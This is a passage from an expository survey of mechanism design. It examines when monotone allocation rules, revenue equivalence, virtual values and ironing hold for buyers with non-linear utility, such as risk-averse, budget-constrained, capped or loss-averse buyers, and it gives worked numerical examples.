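The gain over a posted price depends partly on being able to compensate losers. Chawla and colleagues study a single buyer who distorts probabilities in the same way, and find that the best menu consists of lotteries, each selling the good at a set price with a set probability. Losers receive nothing, so to leave a buyer with utility V the seller must give up V x/g(x) on average instead of V, which is twice as much when g(x) = x² and x = 1/2. Their payment formula is not linear in the allocation rule and gives no closed form for the optimum. But they prove that Myerson's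 posted price earns at least a constant fraction of the best possible revenue, provided the buyer gives appreciable weight to some probability well below 1. As risk aversion grows without such a limit, the seller can extract nearly the buyer's full value.

### Several buyers

For several identical buyers, Gershkov and colleagues solve the problem when g is convex and a version of Myerson's regularity condition holds. Low and middle types have the same chance of winning as they would if they were the only buyer. For higher types, competition makes that chance impossible to provide, and the buyer with the highest value wins. The revenue bound used to prove this applies to every incentive-compatible mechanism, including non-monotone ones, so no rule that gives a higher type a lower chance of winning can earn more.

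With two buyers, uniform values and g(x) = x², a buyer with a value v below 1/2 wins with probability v/(2(1 − v)), and a buyer with a value above 1/2 wins whenever the rival's value is lower. The seller earns 0.503, compared with 5/12, or about 0.417, from the second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. The seller must commit to the auction's rules, because they sometimes require keeping the good and paying both buyers even when a sale would be more profitable. Gershkov and colleagues suggest that sellers rarely use full insurance because legal or budget constraints stop them from compensating losers.

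Buyers who differ from one another are harder to deal with. The natural replacement for the virtual value is the marginal revenue from selling to a type slightly more often,

v − ((1 − F(v))/f(v)) g′(x),

and this depends on x. The seller cannot rank buyers without knowing their chances of winning, and cannot know those chances without ranking the buyers. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, resolve the circularity. In general, a set of winning chances is deliverable only if it passes a separate test for every combination of cutoff types, one cutoff for each buyer. They show that it is enough to run the tests along a single curve through these combinations. The optimal auction equalises the buyers' marginal revenues along that curve. When risk aversion makes revenue concave in x and marginal revenue would turn negative, the seller reduces a low type's chance to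 the point where marginal revenue is zero, and excludes the type only if there is no such point.

One of their examples has two risk-neutral buyers and one risk-averse buyer with g(x) = x², all with values uniform on [0,1]. Their formulas give the following chances of winning.

| Value | Risk-neutral buyer | Risk-averse buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

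The seller favours the risk-averse buyer at low values and the risk-neutral buyers at high ones. Increasing a buyer's probability of winning, x, raises rents at a rate of 2x for the risk-averse buyer and 1 for the others, so serving the risk-averse buyer adds less to rents when x is below 1/2. The two columns cross at a value of about 0.707, where a buyer has a 1/2 chance of having the highest value of the three.

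In this auction, each buyer's chance of winning rises with their own value, but Andreyanov and colleagues assume this by restricting the seller to monotone rules. They acknowledge that constant risk aversion does not make monotonicity necessary. Their theorem therefore identifies the best monotone auction for asymmetric buyers but does not rule out a more profitable non-monotone one.

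## Under what conditions does monotonicity return?

In every non-monotone example so far, buyers either traded some chance of winning for something other than a non-random payment, such as insurance or a less risky price, or differed in how much money they had or their attitude to risk, as well as in value. When a sale rules out both, a buyer with a higher value wins at least as often as one with a lower value, even if utility is not linear in money.

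### Offers on a single scale

Suppose every offer consists of an amount y and a non-random payment p. The amount may be a chance of winning, a quality or a number of hours, as long as a larger number always means more. Preferences satisfy single crossing if, whenever one type finds an offer with a larger y at least as good as an offer with a smaller y, every higher type strictly prefers the offer with the larger y.

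An incentive-compatible rule must then be monotone. If it gave a higher type a smaller amount than a lower type, the lower type would find its own offer at least as good as the higher type's. By single crossing, the higher type would strictly prefer the lower type's offer, which has the larger amount, and so would misreport. Myerson added the two types' constraints so that the payments cancelled. This argument uses both constraints without adding them, so the payments do not have to cancel.

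Single crossing is easiest to check through the Spence–Mirrlees condition, which requires that, at every offer, the rate at which a type would pay for slightly more y rises with type. This implies single crossing because, along a path from a smaller offer to a larger one that keeps one type indifferent, the payment rises at each step by exactly what the extra y is worth to that type. The extra y is worth more to a higher type, who therefore gains at every step.

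A seller who charges each buyer a certain fee, win or lose, can apply the condition directly. A buyer with value v, a chance x of winning and a fee of p will pay for more probability at the rate

[u(v − p) − u(−p)] / [x u′(v − p) + (1 − x) u′(−p)].

The numerator is the utility that winning adds, and the denominator is the average marginal utility of money. A higher value raises the numerator and, if the buyer is risk averse, never raises the denominator, because a winner with more surplus has a lower marginal utility of money. The rate therefore rises with value, so the chance of winning must rise too. For example, a buyer with constant absolute risk aversion of degree 1 who already has a free one-in-two chance of winning will pay for more probability at a rate of 0.92 if their value is 1 and 1.52 if it is 2. Offer B attracted such buyers to a smaller chance only because it charged winners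 and paid losers.

### When types do not line up

Single crossing fails in the raffle with richer and poorer buyers, even though every fee is certain. A poorer buyer will pay for the first small increase in the probability of winning at a rate of 80, and a richer buyer at a rate of 70. Once each has paid 64, the rates are 48 and 69. The poorer buyer will pay the higher rate until the payment reaches about 24, and the richer buyer will after that, so no single order of types holds at every offer. Hard budgets have the same effect. In the ticket example, the buyer with value 10 will pay a higher rate than the buyer with value 4 until the payment reaches 2, and then cannot pay any more.

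Monotonicity also does not guarantee that a rule can be implemented in the raffle. Suppose the seller wants to give poorer buyers a 5 per cent chance and richer buyers, whose values are higher, a 10 per cent chance, and to charge fees that buyers pay whether or not they win. Richer buyers will pay at most 3.50 extra for the better chance, but poorer buyers would also choose it unless it cost at least 3.88 extra. No pair of such fees can therefore implement the rule, even though it is monotone in value.

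Types with more than one component can still fit on one scale. *Strategy-proof Selling* defines single crossing to mean that the indifference curves of any two types meet at most once, and it orders types by how their curves cross. In one of its examples, some buyers differ in how much they enjoy the good and others in how much they dislike paying, but all of them fall into a single order. Under single crossing, truthful mechanisms are monotone in that order. If the menu has finitely many offers, a monotone mechanism is also truthful as long as each type at which the choice switches is indifferent between the two offers.

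### Guesnerie and Laffont's characterisation

Guesnerie and Laffont (1984), in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*, gave conditions under which monotonicity is both necessary and sufficient without quasi-linear utility. Their setting is a relationship between a principal, such as a seller or a government, and an agent with a one-dimensional private type. The agent takes an observable action and receives or makes a certain payment. The conditions are that

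- utility rises with money received and is smooth;
- the rate at which the agent trades money for a larger action moves in the same direction with type at every combination of action and payment, which is the Spence–Mirrlees condition;
- that rate grows no faster than in proportion to the payment when the payment is large.

If the rate rises with type, an action rule that is smooth apart from finitely many kinks or jumps can be implemented if and only if the action never falls as type rises. If the rate falls with type, the action must never rise.

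The last of the three conditions has no counterpart in Myerson's theory. To make a higher type take a larger action, the principal must adjust the payment a little for each step up in type, and these adjustments accumulate. Suppose an agent who has already received t demands further payment at a rate of t² per unit of work. Starting from a payment of 1, the total is 1/(1 − y) after y units, which becomes infinite as y approaches 1, so no finite payment could implement a rule that asked the highest type for one unit. Guesnerie and Laffont remark that the few earlier papers that addressed the problem had overlooked this condition.

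Their main application shows that the direction of monotonicity depends on preferences, and may be the opposite of what the principal wants. A firm run by its workers maximises income per worker, (output − fixed cost + subsidy) divided by the number of workers. A subsidy is worth less to each worker in a larger firm, so utility is not quasi-linear. A government that doesn't know the firm's productivity would like more productive firms to employ more people. But existing workers in a more productive firm have more income to lose by sharing it with a newcomer. When productivity multiplies output, they demand a larger subsidy for each extra worker, so employment cannot rise with productivity in any truthful mechanism. The government can do no better than to set the same employment for every firm, without using what firms know about their productivity.

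Guesnerie and Laffont also find the optimum for a principal who cares about the action but not about the payments. It is the action the principal would choose with full information, except on finitely many intervals of types where that action moves in the forbidden direction. There the principal gives a range of types the same action, chosen so that the average marginal benefit over the range is zero. This is ironing, and it works without quasi-linear utility because, under single crossing, the principal faces the same monotonicity constraint as Myerson's seller.

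These results cover a one-dimensional action and exclude random mechanisms. Guesnerie and Laffont note that the simple equivalence with monotonicity does not extend to several actions.

### Outcomes that cannot be ranked

Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, asks how much of this still holds when outcomes are not numbers. The usual proof that every monotone rule can be implemented relies on quasi-linear utility. Sinander instead chooses payments so that, as type rises, utility from honest reporting grows at the same rate as it would if the outcome and payment were held fixed. This makes small lies unprofitable on average, and a suitably general Spence–Mirrlees condition then makes large ones unprofitable too. Any increasing rule can therefore be implemented, even if some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other.

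The reverse implication, that only increasing rules can be implemented, does require a complete ranking. Sinander's example is the sale of information. One report is more informative than another if it is at least as useful for every decision, but many pairs of reports, such as a forecast of rain and a forecast of wind, are not ranked. A seller can sometimes induce different types to buy unranked reports, so the amount of information need not increase with type. However, two buyers with unranked reports would both gain by sharing them. If the seller must give buyers no reason to share, only increasing rules can be implemented.

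Lotteries are also hard to rank in advance, but buyers' choices sometimes reveal an order. In *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019) define a form of single crossing that doesn't assume an order on the alternatives. It requires that the difference in utility between any two alternatives change sign at most once as type rises, in either direction. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the types that choose each alternative to form an interval. It is also equivalent to a form of monotone choice, in which higher types choose alternatives that are higher in some order.

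Their condition separates two of the earlier cases. With constant absolute risk aversion, a buyer minimises k z + y, where k represents the value, z is the price-weighted chance of winning and y is the corresponding figure for losing. The difference in k z + y between two offers is linear in k, so it changes sign at most once. Offers can therefore be ordered, but by z rather than by the chance of winning. With capped utility, buyers with low and high values chose the mixed-price offer, while those in between chose the fixed-price offer. Since the types that choose the mixed-price offer do not form an interval, no ranking of the two offers, by any measure, would make choices monotone.

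### A fixed price for winners and nothing for losers

Many sales charge only the winner, and charge each type of winner one price. Monotonicity then holds for any buyer whose utility u is concave and strictly increasing, with u(0) = 0. Let v and v′ be a lower and a higher value, x and x′ the chances of winning, and b and b′ the prices on winning. The two incentive constraints are

x′ u(v′ − b′) ≥ x u(v′ − b),

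x u(v − b) ≥ x′ u(v − b′).

Adding them leaves prices inside u, as before. Multiplying them is more useful, because x and x′ then appear on both sides and cancel. If both chances are positive and the lower-value buyer would have a positive surplus at either price, the product gives

u(v′ − b′)/u(v − b′) ≥ u(v′ − b)/u(v − b).

Both sides are the same function, the ratio u(v′ − b)/u(v − b), evaluated at two prices. As the price rises, the logarithm of this ratio changes at the rate

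u′(v − b)/u(v − b) − u′(v′ − b)/u(v′ − b).

The higher-value buyer has more surplus, so their utility is higher and their marginal utility is no higher. The second fraction is therefore smaller, and the ratio rises with the price. The inequality then implies that b′ ≥ b, so the higher-value buyer pays at least as much on winning. By the first constraint, they would accept this only if their chance of winning were at least as good, so x′ ≥ x.

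A few cases remain. If b′ is at least v, it is also at least b, because the lower-value buyer never agrees to pay more than v. If b equals v, the lower-value buyer gains nothing by reporting truthfully and would report v′ if b′ were below v. If x is zero, there is nothing to prove. If x is positive, x′ cannot be zero, because the higher-value buyer could report v and make a profit.

For example, with square-root utility, a price increase from 1 to 3 cuts utility from 1.73 to 1 for a buyer with value 4, and from 2.24 to 1.73 for a buyer with value 6. The first buyer would accept the increase only if the chance of winning rose by at least 73 per cent, and the second only if it rose by at least 29 per cent. This is single crossing again, with the price increase measured by the percentage rise in the chance of winning needed to offset it.

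First-price auctions belong to this class as long as each type bids a single amount. The result holds even if rivals have different value distributions or attitudes to risk, because the proof uses only one buyer's constraints. Fu and colleagues prove that monotonicity also holds with capped utility, even though that function is flat above the cap. They therefore had to offer one type two different prices in their non-monotone example.

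Concavity matters only because it makes u′/u fall as surplus grows. Some convex functions also have this property, including the exponential utility of the risk-loving buyers that Nikolova and colleagues studied. If winners pay a fixed price and losers pay nothing, those buyers must also win more often as their value rises.

The seller can also implement every monotone rule in this way when utility is concave. The price must rise with value just fast enough to make small lies unprofitable, as in the first-price bidding equation. Since neither the chance of winning nor the price falls as value rises, Maskin and Riley's partial converse implies that large lies are unprofitable too.

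### When truth is best whatever others report

Monotonicity also holds in a second-price auction, even though the winner's price depends on the rivals' bids, because the buyer faces no risk once the rivals have reported.

Kazumura and colleagues study mechanisms of this kind for a finite set of outcomes, such as which of several goods a buyer receives. They make weak assumptions about preferences: buyers prefer to pay less, small changes in payment have small effects, and some amount of money can compensate for any change of outcome. They allow income effects of any size. A type is the buyer's whole ranking of combinations of outcome and payment, and they do not assume that types lie on a scale.

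The monotonicity condition compares what two types would pay for the same outcome. Suppose that type S receives outcome a, and type T receives outcome b at a price of p. Each type has a payment for a that would leave it exactly as well off as having b at p. The condition requires S's payment to be at least as large as T's.

This condition is necessary because the price the mechanism charges for a cannot be more than S's payment, or S would report T, and cannot be less than T's payment, or T would report S. S's payment must therefore be at least T's. With quasi-linear utility, this means that the difference in value between a and b is at least as large for S as for T. For a single good, this is Myerson's monotonicity.

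With quasi-linear utility, this condition and the posted-price property, under which every type that gets an outcome pays the same for it, are not enough for truthfulness. A seller who charged 3 for a good but sold it only to buyers who valued it at 5 or more would satisfy both, but a buyer with a value of 4 would lie. Kazumura and colleagues show that the two conditions are sufficient when the set of possible preferences is rich enough. One buyer might value the good at 5.10, and hardly more if they were richer. Another might value it at 4.95, but at 5.30 after receiving about 2 in cash. The seller would sell only to the first buyer. To be as well off without the good as with it at a price of 3, the first buyer would need to receive about 2.10 and the second about 2.30. The second buyer needs more compensation but doesn't get the good, which violates monotonicity, so the condition now rules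 out this way of selling.

The richness assumption guarantees that such buyers exist. If one list of prices is higher than another for every outcome, and the price gaps between outcomes are slightly smaller on the higher list, then the same possible type must be indifferent between all outcomes at the lower prices and also between all outcomes at the higher prices. A set of preferences that depart only slightly from quasi-linearity can satisfy this. The quasi-linear preferences alone do not, because a quasi-linear buyer is indifferent at the same price gaps however high the prices are.

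When preferences are rich, the allocation rule also determines payments completely. Under Myerson's payment identity, the seller can add the same amount to every payment without changing anyone's choice. Suppose instead that a buyer would pay 5.05 for the good, but only 4.95 after losing 1. This buyer takes the good if it costs 5 and going without is free, but goes without it if both prices rise by 1, to 6 and 1. Kazumura and colleagues prove that, under a slightly weaker richness condition, only one payment rule can implement a given allocation rule.

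With one buyer and one good, the best mechanism of this kind is a posted price, and the buyer pays nothing if they don't buy. If G is the distribution of values, the seller chooses the price t that maximises t(1 − G(t)), as Myerson's seller would. Income effects and attitudes to risk affect this choice only through the buyer's value. Knowing exactly how risk-averse buyers are would not help this seller, but a seller who can offer lotteries can profit from knowing it.

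Rich preferences can leave the seller with only one possible mechanism. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, consider the sale of several different goods to buyers who each want at most one. The seller must sell every good, leave identical buyers equally well off, and never pay anyone to take part. If buyers may have any preferences of the kind described above, the only truthful mechanism with voluntary participation that meets these requirements charges the lowest prices at which every buyer can have one of their favourite options. With quasi-linear preferences, other mechanisms also meet the requirements.

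### Why the lotteries are not counterexamples

The non-monotone examples are consistent with the theorem of Kazumura and colleagues, because each offer in them is a lottery over whether the buyer wins and what they pay. If we treat each whole lottery as an outcome, and the payment as an added fee that the buyer owes whether or not they win, the theorem's condition holds, but it no longer concerns the chance of winning.

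In the capped-utility example, a buyer with value 3 who starts with the fixed-price offer and no fee would pay a fee of up to 1/3 to have the mixed-price offer instead. A buyer with value 4 is indifferent between the two offers and would pay nothing to switch. The mechanism gives the mixed-price offer to the buyer who will pay more for it, as monotonicity requires, and that offer happens to have the higher chance of winning.

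The theorem also does not cover hard budgets, because no amount of money can compensate in the required way for a payment the buyer cannot make.

### Insurance makes every monotone rule possible

Under non-linear utility, it is easier to show that monotonicity is sufficient for implementability than that it is necessary. In *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, Dughmi and Peres (2018) prove that if a seller can implement an allocation rule for risk-neutral buyers, the seller can also implement it for risk-averse buyers, without knowing or asking how risk averse they are.

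The construction starts from a mechanism that is truthful for risk-neutral buyers. Let U(v) be the average surplus of an honest buyer with value v. The seller keeps the allocation rule and the average payments but insures buyers fully. A buyer who reports v pays v − U(v) if they win and receives U(v) if they lose.

To see that nobody gains by lying, compare three quantities:

1. Honesty gives the buyer the utility of U(v) for certain.
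2. A lie gives an average surplus of at most U(v), because average payments have not changed and a risk-neutral buyer would not lie.
3. The lie may also carry risk, and a risk-averse buyer values a risky surplus at no more than its average.

The earlier menu offers a one-in-two chance of the good for 1/8, or the good for certain for 1/2. A risk-neutral buyer with a value of 0.7 takes the lottery, which gives an average surplus of 0.225, against 0.2 from the certain purchase. A sufficiently risk-averse buyer with the same value would take the certain purchase, which changes the allocation. Under the insured version, this buyer pays 0.475 on winning and receives 0.225 on losing. The surplus is then 0.225 either way, so the lottery is again the better choice, however risk averse the buyer is.

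The same construction works when the risk comes from rivals' reports, and for any set of outcomes whose value to the buyer is equivalent to a sum of money. Computer scientists had often preferred mechanisms in which telling the truth is best however the random choices turn out, because real buyers dislike risk. Dughmi and Peres argue that risk aversion no longer justifies this preference, because insurance protects truthfulness without restricting the allocation rule. They point out that the seller must calculate each buyer's average surplus, which is impractical for some computational auctions, and must be willing to pay losers.

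As in Maskin and Riley's full-insurance auction, the seller gains nothing from the buyers' dislike of risk, and revenue can never exceed Myerson's optimum. An example from Fu and colleagues shows how much revenue the seller can miss as a result. Suppose a single buyer's value is at least z with probability 1/z, for z from 1 to 1,000. Any price in this range earns 1 on average, and no mechanism earns more from a risk-neutral buyer. Now let the buyer's utility be capped at a surplus of 1. The seller can then always sell at the reported value minus 1. Honest reporting gives the buyer a surplus of 1, which is already the cap, so understating the value to get a lower price brings no extra utility. This earns about 6.9 on average, and the advantage grows without bound as the upper limit on values rises.

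Dughmi and Peres acknowledge that their result takes the allocation rule as given, though a seller might have chosen a different rule for risk-averse buyers. The result suits a designer who cares only about who gets what, such as a public body that wants the good to go to the buyer with the highest value.

### Monotonicity by setting

The table covers a single good and assumes buyers' values are independent. Unless otherwise noted in the entry, "risk averse" means that a buyer maximises expected utility, where utility is a concave function of surplus.

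| Setting | Is monotonicity necessary? | Is it sufficient? | Is the revenue optimum monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same risk-averse utility for all types, one certain fee win or lose | Yes | Yes | Yes, among such mechanisms |
| Same risk-averse utility, fixed price for winners, nothing from losers | Yes | Yes | Yes, among such mechanisms |
| Truth best whatever rivals report, certain outcomes, nothing from losers, no hard budgets | Yes, for given reports by rivals | Yes, for given reports by rivals | Yes, among such mechanisms |
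| Linear utility up to a known, common budget | Yes | No, the highest payment must fit the budget | Yes |
| Same constant absolute risk aversion, any payments | No | Yes, with insurance | Yes, for identical buyers |
| Other shared risk-averse utility, any payments | No | Yes, with insurance | Under Maskin and Riley's conditions, but not always |
| Risk aversion that varies with value | No | Yes, with insurance | Not always |
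| Constant risk aversion without expected utility | No | Yes, with insurance | Yes for one buyer; for several identical buyers under further conditions |
| Private budgets | Only among buyers with the same budget | No | Not always |
| Income effects and differing savings | No | No, if fees are certain | Not always |

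## What replaces revenue equivalence, virtual values and ironing?

Myerson's payment identity fixes payments and, when averaged over types, gives the virtual value. Ironing then corrects virtual values that fall as the type rises. Without linear utility, the identity fails even for monotone allocation rules, so a seller who knows exactly how often each type will win may still not know what buyers will pay on average.

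### One allocation rule, two revenues

Suppose a single buyer values the good at 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and has capped utility with a cap of 3. The seller can offer either of two menus. Under both, the buyer wins with probability 3/4 if their value is 1, always wins if it is 2 or 3, and pays nothing if they lose.

| Value | Single-price menu | Average payment | Two-price menu | Average payment |
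|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | price of 1 | 0.75 | price of 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | price of 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 with probability 3/4, −1 with probability 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | price of 1.25 | 1.25 | 3 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/2 | 1.50 |

A price of −1 means the buyer gets the good and 1 in cash. Nobody gains by misreporting under either menu, yet average revenue is 1 under the single-price menu and about 1.08 under the two-price menu.

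The extra revenue comes from the buyer with value 3, who must not gain by reporting 2. Under the single-price menu, reporting 2 would give this buyer 1 more than it gives a buyer with value 2, because every win is worth 1 more to them. Under the two-price menu, a quarter of cases are wins at a price of −1, which already give a buyer with value 2 a surplus of 3. Additional value adds no utility in those cases, so the advantage falls to 3/4 and the seller can charge the buyer with value 3 another 1/4.

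In Myerson's theory, a truthful buyer's utility rises with value at a rate equal to the chance of winning, so the allocation rule determines the payment rule up to a constant. With non-linear utility, the rate also depends on the prices, which is why first-price and second-price auctions earned 4/9 and 1/3 from buyers with square-root utility, although the higher-value buyer won in both.

### A kink in the buyer's valuation

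The payment identity can also fail when utility is linear in money. *Mechanism Design Without Revenue Equivalence* (Carbajal and Ely, 2012) studies buyers whose valuations have kinks. In one example, a buyer with type t between 0 and 1 gains t per unit up to an amount t and loses t per unit beyond it.

The seller gives each type t its favourite amount, which is t. Nobody gains by lying, whether the seller charges nothing or t²/2. With types uniform on [0,1], revenue is 0 in the first case and 1/6 in the second, although the allocation rule is the same and the lowest type gets zero utility in both.

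The worth of a fixed amount x rises with the buyer's type at a rate of 3x just below type x and x just above it, so it has a kink at type x. Each type t receives t units, the amount at which this kink occurs, so honest utility can grow at more than one rate. It grows at 2t when the good is free, and at t when the seller charges t²/2.

Carbajal and Ely replace the payment identity with a range, letting honest utility grow at any rate between the slopes on the two sides of the kink, subject to a condition they call integral monotonicity. For any two types, the growth in honest utility between them must be at least the difference in how much they value the lower type's outcome, and at most the difference in how much they value the higher type's outcome. Two mechanisms with the same allocation rule can therefore earn different revenues, within limits set by that rule. The condition compares valuations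 instead of amounts, so it does not require a monotone allocation rule and applies even to outcomes that have no natural order.

The seller's objective still has the form of a virtual value, but (1 − F)/f now multiplies a growth rate that the seller partly chooses. Carbajal and Ely apply this to a loss-averse buyer. Suppose the buyer's type t is uniform on [0,1], the buyer values each unit at t, and the seller can supply up to one unit. The buyer expects to get t units and loses a further 1/2 for each unit of shortfall, even if they stay out of the sale.

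The best menu gives nothing to types below 0.25, exactly the expected amount to types between 0.25 and 0.75, and the whole unit to types above 0.75. Buyers who understated their type would get less than they expect, which helps deter them from doing so. The menu earns 0.427, compared with 0.25 from a buyer without loss aversion.

### Why two prices are enough

Under capped utility, the identity fails even though the good is worth a plain sum of money to the buyer. The two-price menu above belongs to a class of mechanisms that Fu and colleagues introduced for this case. A winner with value v pays either v, which leaves no surplus, or v − C, which leaves a surplus equal to the cap. They prove that a seller who uses only these two prices loses no revenue, provided that losers neither pay nor receive anything and winners never pay more than their value. The proof takes any such auction and changes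 it in two steps:

1. If a price leaves an honest winner with a surplus above C, raise it until the surplus is C. The winner is just as well off, the seller earns more, and nobody finds it more attractive to imitate this buyer.
2. If a price leaves an honest winner with a surplus w between 0 and C, replace it with v − C with probability w/C and with v otherwise. The average price is still v − w, and the honest winner's expected utility is still w. A buyer who misreports now faces a wider spread of prices with the same average, which is never better for them because capped utility is concave.

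For example, if a buyer has a value of 3 and a cap of 2, the second step replaces a price of 2 with an even chance of paying 1 or 3. A buyer with value 4 who misreports and wins would get a utility of 2 at the fixed price, but expects only 1.5 at the random one. Neither step changes who wins, so the result holds for both monotone and non-monotone rules.

### The incentive condition and a linear programme

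Once there are only two prices, two numbers describe each type's offer. Let c(v) be the chance of winning at price v − C, and n(v) the chance of winning at price v, which leaves the buyer no surplus. Type v then wins with total probability x(v) = c(v) + n(v) and gets utility C c(v) from reporting truthfully.

Take a value v and a higher value v′, no more than C apart. If the higher-value buyer reports v, they get C whenever the price is v − C, because the cap still applies, and v′ − v whenever the price is v. If the lower-value buyer reports v′, their surplus is v′ − v less on every win than an honest buyer's. Neither gains by lying if

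(v′ − v) n(v) ≤ C [c(v′) − c(v)] ≤ (v′ − v) x(v′).

Fu and colleagues prove that this condition, holding for all such pairs, is necessary and sufficient for incentive compatibility, so buyers also gain nothing from larger lies.

For nearby values, the condition allows honest utility to grow at any rate between n(v) and x(v), whereas Myerson's rate was exactly x(v). As value rises, the chance c of winning at the lower price can never fall, but the total chance x can fall if n falls by more than c rises. This happened in the original two-offer example, where c rose from 1/2 to 2/3 while n fell from 1/3 to 0.

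The condition and the average payment, v x(v) − C c(v), are both linear in the chances of winning, so with finitely many possible values a linear programme can find the best mechanism. For one buyer with T possible values, the programme has 2T variables and on the order of T² constraints. For the buyer in the table above, it has six variables, and its solution is the two-price menu. With several buyers, its size grows with the square of the total number of types.

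The programme uses neither virtual values nor ironing. Since it doesn't impose monotonicity, it will find a non-monotone rule if one earns the most. But it gives a numerical answer for one distribution and one cap, whereas Myerson's formula shows how the best auction depends on the distribution.

### An upper bound in three parts

To say something general about revenue, Fu and colleagues replace the payment identity with an upper bound. Write φ⁺ for the virtual value, or zero if the virtual value is negative, and (v − C)⁺ for v − C, or zero if that is negative. For any incentive-compatible two-price mechanism, the average payment is at most

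E[φ⁺(v) x(v)] + E[φ⁺(v) c(v)] + E[(v − C)⁺ c(v)].

The proof treats the buyer as paying v on every win and receiving a rebate of C with probability c(v). By the incentive condition, the average rebate must grow with value at a rate of at least n. Since n = x − c, a buyer with value v pays on average at most

v x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(s) ds + ∫₀ᵛ c(s) ds.

The first two terms are Myerson's payment for the rule x, so their average is the expected virtual value of the winning types. The last integral is the extra revenue that risk aversion makes possible. Fu and colleagues bound it separately below and above the cap.

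- Below the cap, they reduce c to the smallest function that still stops buyers from understating their values. This cannot lower revenue, because v − C is negative there. The new function is convex, so the area under it up to v is at most half of v c(v). It is therefore no larger than Myerson's payment for the rule c, which is the remaining area. This gives the second term of the bound.
- Above the cap, c never falls, so the integral from C to v is at most (v − C) c(v). This gives the third term.

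Myerson's optimal auction maximises the expected virtual value, so in the regular case its revenue is at least as large as each of the first two terms. The third term is at most the revenue of a modified second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays either the second-highest bid or their own bid minus C, whichever is larger. If all buyers share the same cap, the optimal revenue is therefore at most three times that of the better of these two auctions.

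The bound holds whether or not x is monotone, and both auctions it uses for comparison are monotone. So with capped utility, regular distributions and no payments from losers, a non-monotone rule earns at most three times as much as the better of two simple monotone auctions.

### Why the bound needs all three parts

Without its third term, the bound would fail in the earlier example, where a buyer's value is at least z with probability 1/z, for z from 1 to h, and their utility is capped at 1. The seller would earn 1 from a risk-neutral buyer but earns ln h from this one, and that ln h comes from values above the cap.

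If h and the cap are both 1,000, no value exceeds the cap and the third term is zero. Fu and colleagues show that a two-price menu still earns about 1.55. Under this menu, a buyer with value 500 gets the good and pays 500 with probability 0.6, and gets the good and receives 500 in cash with probability 0.3. The buyer's average payment is about 150. Under Myerson's identity, the buyer would pay only 76 for the same allocation rule, and the rule as a whole would earn 1. The bound for this menu is 1.60, so it is nearly exact here.

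### The first-price auction as a safe choice

If each type of winner pays a single price and losers pay nothing, part of the payment identity still holds. Fu and colleagues show that the chance of winning determines payments completely when it strictly increases with value. Payments grow at Myerson's rate unless this would leave winners with a surplus above C, in which case the price is v − C. The result requires a monotone rule, which every incentive-compatible mechanism of this kind has.

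Take two buyers with values uniform on [0,1] and a cap of 0.25. In the first-price auction, buyers with values up to 0.5 bid half their value, as risk-neutral buyers would. Buyers with higher values bid v − 0.25, because a lower bid would reduce their chance of winning without adding to their utility when they win. The first-price auction earns 0.4375, while the second-price auction earns 0.333, or 0.417 with the best reserve price.

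With two or more identical buyers in the regular case, the first-price auction earns at least a fifth of the optimal revenue. By a theorem of Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, a second-price auction without a reserve price earns at least half as much as Myerson's optimum. The first-price auction earns at least as much as either that auction or the modified second-price auction. In the bound on the optimal revenue, two terms are each at most Myerson's optimum and the third is at most the modified auction's revenue, so the optimal revenue is at most 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 times the first-price revenue.

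A fifth replacement is a worst-case guarantee. In the uniform example, the winner's value averages 0.667, and no auction in this class can collect more than that, so the first-price auction earns at least 66 per cent of the optimum. The seller can also run it without knowing the cap or the distribution of values. When buyers have different caps or distributions, the first-price auction's equilibrium is hard to analyse, but Fu and colleagues show that some mechanism with a single price for each type earns at least a third of the optimum.

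All these comparisons leave out mechanisms in which losers pay or receive money. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction is hard to justify for risk-averse buyers, who would be willing to buy insurance. They leave open how well the first-price auction would compare if the seller could offer insurance.

### Ranking buyers by their demand

*Selling to Non-linear Agents* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2026) gives an approach that works for many kinds of utility. It starts from a per-unit price p, at which the buyer can choose any chance z of winning and pays z p whether or not they win. The buyer's demand curve gives the chance of winning they would buy at each price. In the ticket example, the best menu amounted to a per-unit price of 4, at which the buyer with value 10 could afford only a one-half chance.

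With several buyers, the seller must decide who wins. Value alone does not determine who is willing to pay more, because the answer depends on what the seller offers. Feng and colleagues therefore give each buyer a random rank between 0 and 1, with 0 the best, based on their demand curve:

1. For each q between 0 and 1, the seller works out the price p(q) at which the buyer's expected demand, averaged over possible types, is q.
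2. Each buyer reports a demand curve. The seller draws the buyer's rank so that it is q or better with a probability equal to the buyer's reported demand at p(q).
3. The seller applies the rules of an auction for risk-neutral buyers to these ranks. The other buyers' ranks determine the cutoff that a buyer's rank must meet to win.
4. Win or lose, each buyer pays the price at their cutoff multiplied by their reported demand at that price.

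Each buyer in effect faces a per-unit price that depends only on the others' reports, and gets the chance of winning they asked for at that price. So reporting their true demand curve is optimal whatever the others do. Baisa's mechanism also asks for demand curves, but buyers could gain by exaggerating them.

Suppose two buyers compete, and each is equally likely to be of either type in the ticket example. A buyer with value 4 always draws a rank between 0.25 and 0.75. A buyer with value 10 draws a rank better than that range half the time and worse than it half the time. So when the two types meet, each is equally likely to rank higher. Ranking by the smaller of value and budget would always put the buyer with value 4 first, while ranking by value alone would always put the buyer with value 10 first.

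### What marginal revenue means here

Posting the price p(q), which sells to one buyer with probability q, earns R(q) = q p(q) on average. The slope of R is the marginal revenue from selling slightly more often. For a risk-neutral buyer, it equals Myerson's virtual value. Feng and colleagues use it in the same way for other buyers, so the seller gives the good to the buyer whose rank has the highest marginal revenue, if that is positive. If R is not concave, the seller replaces it with the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it, which is ironing applied to ranks.

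The method requires that demand not rise with the price and that a better rank never lower a buyer's chance of winning. The chance of winning need not rise with value, and with private budgets a buyer with a higher value can win less often, as in the ticket example.

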